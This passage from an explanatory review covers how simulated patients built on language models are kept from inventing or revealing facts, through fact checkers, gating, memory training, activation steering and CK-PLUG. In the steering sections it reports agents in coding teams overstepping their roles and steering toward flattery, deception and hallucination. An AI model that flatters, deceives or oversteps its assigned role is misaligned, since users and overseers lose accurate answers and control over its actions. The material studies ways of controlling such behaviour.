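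These patients are hard to check because a vague or confused answer may still be true. Suppose the record lists chest pain and a blood pressure drug, but no diabetes. "My chest feels heavy" or a mention of a blood pressure pill should pass, but a mention of a diabetes pill should not. A model extracts the medical claims from each reply, and a search finds the five closest entries for each claim in an index built from a large medical vocabulary. The entries include details such as what a drug treats. A model then compares the claims with those entries and the patient's record. If it finds an invented claim, the patient model gets specific feedback and rewrites the reply, up to twice.

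Mansouri and colleagues found that the replies preserved 93.3% of the facts at the strongest noise setting in this comparison, down from 99.6% without noise, although the wording changed a great deal. They also report that, in a held-out subset, no claim flagged as an invention reached the diagnostic model. This shows that the rewriting works, but it does not measure how many inventions the checker failed to flag. The checker also lets through some vague claims, such as "I feel weird", because they contain nothing it can verify.

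This kind of checking suits medical facts better than life stories. VeriSim discards non-medical content before the comparison. It separately checks that the patient's age, sex and occupation stay the same, but it would probably miss Dana's invented divorce. A checker for Dana would have to compare every personal claim with her profile, which covers little of what she says in an hour.

### What a gate does not reach

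The program builds the prompt from the profile and the dialogue, so a gate on the profile alone doesn't filter the dialogue. If the transcript includes something the counsellor said after Dana left the room, the model receives it and may still use it several turns later, as in Zhang's tests. Once Dana has told the counsellor about her father, that fact also stays in the transcript. This is appropriate while the two of them are alone, but if her manager joins the call, closing the gate won't withhold the fact from the model unless the program also edits the transcript.

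A gate also doesn't change what the model learned in training, so Dana could still explain nicotine receptors. ReverieMem's characters answered about a fifth of the questions they should have declined, even though the search had no access to facts outside their view. When Tang and colleagues removed the first-person scene summaries but kept the filter, the characters answered more than half of those questions. They may have remembered the novels, inferred an answer from permitted facts or guessed, and the test doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

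### Hiding a fact the model does not have

Suppose the trainee counsellor asks in the second minute whether Dana's parents are in good health. A model that has her father's death in its prompt can dodge the question. A model without it might reasonably say that they are both fine. Forty minutes later the gate opens, and her father turns out to have died of lung cancer. The contradiction is unintended, but the trainee might take it for a realistic lie or a fault in the software.

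The psychotherapy study comes closest to testing a patient who hides something the model hasn't been given, though it doesn't count inventions. Its gated patients were in the guarded state on 223 turns, when their prompts contained no sensitive facts. In a separate rating, the same model found more than guarded talk in 38 of the replies (17%). Some patients may have invented something personal or elaborated on a neutral fact, or the rater may have been too generous. Evoke-Sim's counts of ungrounded statements don't settle whether withholding leads to invention, because it had mixed effects on them. Zhang's measure can't detect invention, since a character who made up a hiding place would still have a net use of zero.

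The clinicians and trainees rated the guarded Sam about equally realistic with and without the gate (4.05 and 3.95 out of 5), so a model can apparently play a reticent person for about 14 turns without having the secret. However, they rated the gated Sam as less responsive to their empathy (2.70 compared with 3.20). That difference could be chance, but it could also arise because reticent people tend to give something away. A person hiding a death may hesitate at the word "father", but a model that has not received that fact has no basis for producing the hesitation. VeriSim avoids this problem by giving the model the secret. Its patient may deny drinking at first and admit it after sympathetic questions, but the secret stays hidden until then only if the model follows its instructions.

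A compromise is to give the model the outward signs of the secret, just as the character view reports that Alex put something away. Sam's guarded prompt does this a little by mentioning that things at home feel tense. Dana's could say that she changes the subject when people ask about her parents, and that she must not claim they are well. The wording needs care, because a model that knows how stories about smokers tend to go might guess the cancer from an obvious enough hint. The model may also ignore the instruction about her parents, but the prompt would still contain no account of her father's death for Dana to repeat.

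## Can training or steering inside the model control role knowledge?

Training and activation steering act on the model itself, so unlike a gate they could change how it uses the facts in its prompt.

### Training a model to rely on its memories

Cheng, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *PsyMem*, trained two small open-weight models to answer from retrieved memories. They took 38,962 conversations from 539 novels and turned each novel into a graph of characters, events and relationships. For each line of dialogue, they searched the graph for relevant memories and trained the models to produce the line from those memories, the character's profile and the dialogue so far. They also mixed in irrelevant memories to teach the models to ignore them.

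In the first stage of training, the model learns to speak in character without any memories. The second stage adds the memories. It also adds ordinary chat data so that the model loses less of its general ability, and the researchers attached character profiles to this data.

The test used 50 characters from novels published after June 2024, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. It compared nine general models and five built for role-play, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows percentage scores for using memories correctly and sensibly.

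| Model | No added training | Role-play training without memories | Role-play training with memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 83.2 | 44.2 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 53.0 | 91.8 |

Most of the rise from 53.0 to 91.8 recovers points lost in the role-play training. The gain over the original models is six or seven points, and GPT-4o (94.4) and DeepSeek-R1 (95.0) score higher with no such training. The middle column may be the more useful result for developers, because training a model to sound like a character can apparently make it worse at using the memories it receives. CharacterGLM-6B, an older model built for role-play, scores only 40.2.

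Cheng and colleagues justify the method by arguing that existing models play famous characters better than ordinary ones, which they illustrate with 20 of each. They compared scores for attributes such as personality and values, not the memory score. The main test shows that the method helps with people the model hasn't encountered in training. Because the test has no separate group of famous characters, it can't show whether a model playing Beethoven would follow a supplied memory that conflicts with what it learned about him in training.

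The training also doesn't teach a character to wait before mentioning a memory. It rewards the model for using relevant memories, so it might even make Dana mention her father sooner. The training data include 800 questions that a character should decline because the answer lies outside their world, but no score in the main comparison measures whether the trained models decline such questions.

### How activation steering works

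As a model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of several thousand numbers, its *activation*, and passes it to the next layer. Texts that share a trait, such as politeness, often shift these activations in a similar direction. To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on examples with the trait and on matched examples without it, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

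v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation without it

While the model writes, a program then adds this vector at the same layer:

h′ = h + a·v

where h is the activation the model would otherwise have had, h′ the steered activation and a the strength.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers and a developer wants Dana to be more guarded. Two guarded replies give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), which average (4, 2). Two open replies to the same questions give (1, 2) and (1, 4), which average (1, 3). Subtracting the open average from the guarded average gives v = (3, −1).

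Now the counsellor asks about Dana's parents, and the model's activation is h = (2, 3). For simplicity, suppose the later layers can produce only an evasive reply or an open one. They compute d, the first number minus the second, and the chance of an evasive reply is 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

| Strength a | Steered activation h′ | Chance of an evasive reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 3) | 27% |
| 0.5 | (3.5, 2.5) | 73% |
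| 1 | (5, 2) | 95% |
| 4 | (14, −1) | almost 100% |

The last row looks best, but no example had a first number above 5. In a real network, the later layers receive few such inputs during training, and the text tends to become incoherent when they do. A developer therefore has to search for a push strong enough to have a noticeable effect but weak enough not to damage the language.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, steered a Qwen model at each layer and got the largest effect at layers 11 to 13. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Own Role*, used an older Qwen model for a different purpose and found that layers 16 to 20 worked best. They suggest that the early layers haven't yet formed a representation of the role, while the representations in the last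 layers are harder to steer.

Averaging also limits what v can contain. If twenty guarded replies each conceal a different secret, the secrets largely cancel out and the guardedness remains. Steering is therefore well suited to controlling a character's manner, and perhaps its willingness to answer, but is unlikely to work well for choosing which fact the character reveals.

### Traits are easier to steer than people

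Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested how well steering works for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts that call for it and five that call for the opposite or something neutral. They paired each prompt with 20 questions and computed a vector at layer 15 from the resulting 200 examples. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly the steered replies showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100. The table compares steering in this model with a plain prompt that says "You are" followed by a description.

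| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as flattery or deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Recognizable types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply the facts about a particular person. They argue that a Curie vector may change the style of a reply without adding facts from her biography.

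This result is consistent with averaging, but the evidence is indirect, because the score measures how much a reply resembles Curie and doesn't count correct facts about her. Steering also damaged the text. Coherence averaged 49.3 across all behaviours, against about 88 under prompting, and relevance to the question fell to 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. A garbled reply won't sound much like Curie even if the model knows her life story. Some of the study's results also conflict. In its experiments with different steering strengths, types such as the pirate reached higher peak scores than personality traits, the reverse of the order in the table.

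Steering every behaviour at the same layer may have put some at a disadvantage, and the results come from only one 8-billion-parameter model. Asking the model steered to play Curie factual questions would be more informative than another style rating.

Steering with a vector can also make a model invent much more. "Hallucination" was one of the behaviours tested, and steering raised its score by more than 60 points over prompting. The experiment doesn't address whether steering in the opposite direction would make a simulated client invent less.

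### Steering a patient's impairment

The best evidence for steering simulated patients comes from simulating people with cognitive impairment, where what matters is mostly the patient's manner. StsPatient, which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built for this purpose in *Beyond Prompt*, has separate vectors for problems with memory, attention, processing speed, reasoning and social cognition.

Each vector comes from two kinds of contrast. The first is between an instruction to play a patient with the impairment and an instruction to play a healthy person. The second is between impaired and healthy answers to the same question. For example, when asked about yesterday, the patient with a failing memory says, "I read some books at home... oh, in school?", while the healthy person reports having had a great time at the gym.

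StsPatient sets severity in an unusual way. The program first searches for the smallest strength a at which the impairment is visible and the language still holds together. Since the vector has length 1, a is also the length of the push, and the search runs from 1 to 6. Below 1 the push has too little effect, and above 6 the text becomes incoherent. After that a stays fixed, and the program decides at random, token by token, whether to apply it:

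h′ = h + z·a·v

where z is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. At s = 0.3, about three tokens in ten get the full push. The average push is s·a·v, the same as a constant push at 30% of the strength. But Zhang, Zhu and colleagues argue that behaviour responds erratically to small changes in a constant strength, and that the random version gives smoother control.

The test used 100 outpatient cases, each simulated with all five impairments, in ten-turn conversations. With GPT-5 as the therapist, human raters gave StsPatient, running on Qwen3-8B, 3.96 for authenticity. The best prompt-based score was 3.65 on Qwen3-8B and 3.83 on GPT-5, a much stronger model. StsPatient reportedly controlled severity 18.5% better than the best competing method.

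None of the prompt-based simulators was designed for cognitive impairment, because no such system existed. A prompt written for that purpose might narrow the gap. The severity setting is also only a probability, with no fixed relation to a clinical scale. Still, the result is credible and doesn't contradict Bas and Novak, because a failing memory affects how a person talks.

The patient gets details wrong, but the method doesn't control which ones. A developer could use such a vector to make Dana vague, but not to make her vague about her father and clear about her night shifts.

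### Making a simulated user less like an assistant

Models trained as assistants tend to stay helpful even when they play the person asking for help. This *assistant bias* may be one reason why Evoke-Sim's whole-profile clients gave in easily to a confrontational counsellor. Jeong and colleagues looked for the bias in a model's activations. They had Qwen 3.5 9B read 720 real conversations between a user and an assistant and reflect on each one twice, once from each side. They then subtracted the activations for one reflection from those for the other to get a *user role vector*. The subtraction removes most of the topic, because both reflections concern the same conversation.

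Steering along this direction made requests shorter, plainer and more casual. At layer 11, it raised a judge model's rating of how closely the requests resembled a real user's from 1.51 to 3.76 out of 5, while steering the opposite way lowered the rating to 1.05. The maximum strength was 0.3, because larger values degraded the simulation. Strength here is a fraction of the activation's length, so it isn't comparable with StsPatient's.

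Real users also give up. The researchers showed the model real conversations turn by turn and asked whether the user would now leave. Steering raised the share of conversations with an early exit from 48% to 67%, but it barely helped the model find the right moment. The model picked the exact turn in 4.4% of conversations without steering, 5.9% at strength 0.2, and 4.4% at strength 0.3. Constant steering could have the same problem with disclosure, where a vector might make Dana more or less forthcoming without helping her disclose things at the right time.

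In a tutoring task, the model played a student struggling with mathematics. The table shows the percentage of the student's messages that contain each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Real students | No steering | Steering at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Misunderstands | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Makes a mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| Asks for clarification | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

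Steering raised the number of misunderstandings almost to the real students' level, but it also produced far too much doubt and too many mistakes, and it did not reduce the number of questions, which was already too high. Overall similarity to the real students rose from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. A written profile of the individual student raised the score much more, from 2.57 to 3.43, when the model also reasoned step by step.

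Steering also combines poorly with a profile in the prompt. When the prompt already described the student's writing style and message length, steering at 0.3 lowered similarity from 3.49 to 3.20. Conversations at that strength were also the most likely to rank last of four for how clearly they expressed the profile. Steering towards users in general seems to weaken the traits of the particular user. A simulated client like Dana could therefore resist pressure convincingly but lose some of her individual character.

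### Steering a role to decline

In an earlier paper, *Tell Me What You Don’t Know*, Liu, An and colleagues (2024) tried to steer characters to decline questions outside their knowledge. They gave the model pairs of questions, one that a character should answer and one that it should decline, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They then set to zero the components that varied too much from pair to pair and used the rest to push the model towards declining.

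The benchmark has four kinds of question that a model should decline. A model playing Gandalf might be asked about Harry Potter's aunt, how to become as omnipotent as he is (his profile says he isn't), how he used invisibility spells, though he never used any, or whether he was there when Goldberry said farewell to Frodo. GPT-4o scored four small models' answers from 0 to 2, and the table gives the averages.

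| Method | Questions to answer | Another fictional world | Contradicts the profile | False claim about the story | Event the character missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on module | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Steering | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

Steering's main advantage, shown in the first column, is that it hardly worsened the characters' answers to questions they should answer, whereas both kinds of fine-tuning did. But its gains are smaller than the averages suggest. Nearly all of the improvement on other fictional worlds comes from one model, Qwen2-7B, because the other three already scored close to 2. For events the character missed, human raters saw no improvement from steering (1.02 with and without it), while both kinds of fine-tuning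 reached 1.14.

Liu, An and colleagues offer an explanation for the columns with weak results. They trained simple classifiers on the model's activations to detect questions it should decline. The classifiers did well on questions that were about another world or contradicted the character's profile, but much worse on those that made false claims about the story or concerned events the character had missed. If the activations barely differ between a question about Goldberry's farewell, which Gandalf missed, and one about a scene he attended, a steering vector has little to amplify.

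Two years later, CHARM's parametric overrides showed that models don't leak knowledge only because they fail to recognize a boundary. The two benchmarks also give different estimates of how common leaks are. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.97 out of 2 on the other benchmark for declining questions about other worlds, but it abstained on only 37.5% of CHARM's items, probably in large part because those were multiple choice.

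### Steering only when the role slips

Steering at a constant strength also affects replies that were fine without it, so Yang and colleagues made the strength depend on what the model is doing. They studied teams of agents that write software together, each with one job. In *role overstepping*, an agent does another agent's job, such as when a code reviewer starts rewriting the program instead of commenting on it.

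For each role, the vector is the average difference between activations with and without the written role instruction, so adding it strengthens an effect that the prompt already has. A small classifier, trained on earlier runs with and without overstepping, estimates at each token the probability p that the agent is leaving its role. The program then applies

h′ = h + a·p·v

The push is at 5% of its full strength when p is 0.05 and near full strength when p is 0.9. In one printed example, p begins to rise before the reviewer writes any code, which gives the push time to take effect.

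The table shows the results for one of the team systems, ChatDev, running on Qwen2.5-7B, over a benchmark of 1,200 programming tasks.

| Method | Tasks with overstepping (%) | Quality of the software (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Role instruction only | 42.7 | 0.755 |
| Examples added to the prompt | 25.9 | 0.813 |
| Check each reply and regenerate | 15.3 | 0.811 |
| Fine-tuning | 11.5 | 0.830 |
| Constant steering | 5.9 | 0.821 |
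| Steering scaled by the detector | 7.8 | 0.838 |

Scaling the steering strength prevented about two percentage points less overstepping than constant steering, but it produced better software. Constant steering also occasionally turned good replies into meaningless text. Switching full-strength steering on and off at p = 0.5 prevented less overstepping than scaling and produced worse software.

The evidence for conditional steering is fairly strong within this setting. The method also had the lowest overstepping rate of the five main methods in a second team system with a different model, cutting it from 25.3% to 7.8%. But it controls only which job an agent does. A reviewer who stays in role still knows how to write the program and can describe every change it needs. Role knowledge is harder to control, because a sentence from Dana can be entirely in character and still contain the fact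 she should have withheld.

### Adjusting reliance on the prompt

*Parameters vs. Context* (2025) uses CK-PLUG to control whether an answer follows supplied text or the model's own knowledge when the two conflict. CK-PLUG adjusts the probabilities of the next token and leaves the activations unchanged.

At each token, CK-PLUG compares two predictions from the same model, p without the supplied text and p′ with it. It measures the uncertainty of each by its entropy,

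H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

which is higher when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The *confidence gain* is H(p) − H(p′). If it is negative, the supplied text has made the model less certain, which suggests a conflict. Only then does CK-PLUG replace the prediction, giving each leading candidate x the score

α log p(x) + (1 − α) log [p′(x)/p(x)]

and converting the scores back into probabilities. The first term is what the model believed anyway, and the second is what the text changed. The setting α determines how much each counts.

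For example, Dana is about to say when she starts work. Without her profile, the model gives "morning" 90% and "evening" 10%. With the profile, which says she works nights, it gives them 40% and 60%. The entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.97, so the confidence gain is −0.50 and CK-PLUG adjusts the prediction. With α = 0, "evening" gets 93%. With α = 1, it gets 10%, the same as without the profile. At α = 0.5, the two terms for the prediction without the profile cancel, leaving a slightly flattened version of the prediction with the profile, in which "evening" gets 55%.

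CK-PLUG works on the questions it was built for. The researchers gave Llama3-8B passages with false answers. Of the replies that matched either the passage or the model's own knowledge, the share that matched its own knowledge was 43.5% without CK-PLUG, 9.9% with α = 0 and 71.9% with α = 1. The other three models, also of about 7 billion parameters, showed similar ranges.

None of these tests involved a role, and a character raises a problem that a question about a false passage doesn't, because CK-PLUG treats the supplied text as one source. Setting α to 0 would make Dana sound less like a generic smoker, but it would most favor the words that her profile makes much more likely, and "cancer" could easily be one of them. Increasing reliance on the profile might therefore make her mention her father as well as her night shifts, and reducing it would suppress both.

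### Could steering hold back a single fact?

None of these studies steers the disclosure of a single fact. For Dana, a developer could try combining the two nearest methods, Liu, An and colleagues' vector that pushes the model towards declining and Yang and colleagues' detector. The examples used to build the vector would have to keep the questions, her mood and the rest of her replies the same, and differ only in whether she mentions her father's death. A classifier would then estimate when she is about to mention it, and the developer would apply the vector only before she trusts the counsellor.

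Such an experiment would need to measure more than whether Dana stays silent about her father. The vector might suppress all talk of parents or illness, so the test should count how often she still answers harmless questions about her family. It should also check whether she invents something while the vector is applied, and that she tells the counsellor about her father once steering stops. Replies should be scored separately for coherence, since an incoherent reply wouldn't disclose anything either.

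Even if this worked, it would be of little use where gating is available. Steering would be more useful for knowledge that a gate can't block, such as Dana's pharmacology. A developer could contrast a smoker's and a pharmacologist's explanations of morning cravings and steer the model towards the smoker's. That would change manner as much as knowledge, and steering has so far worked best on manner.
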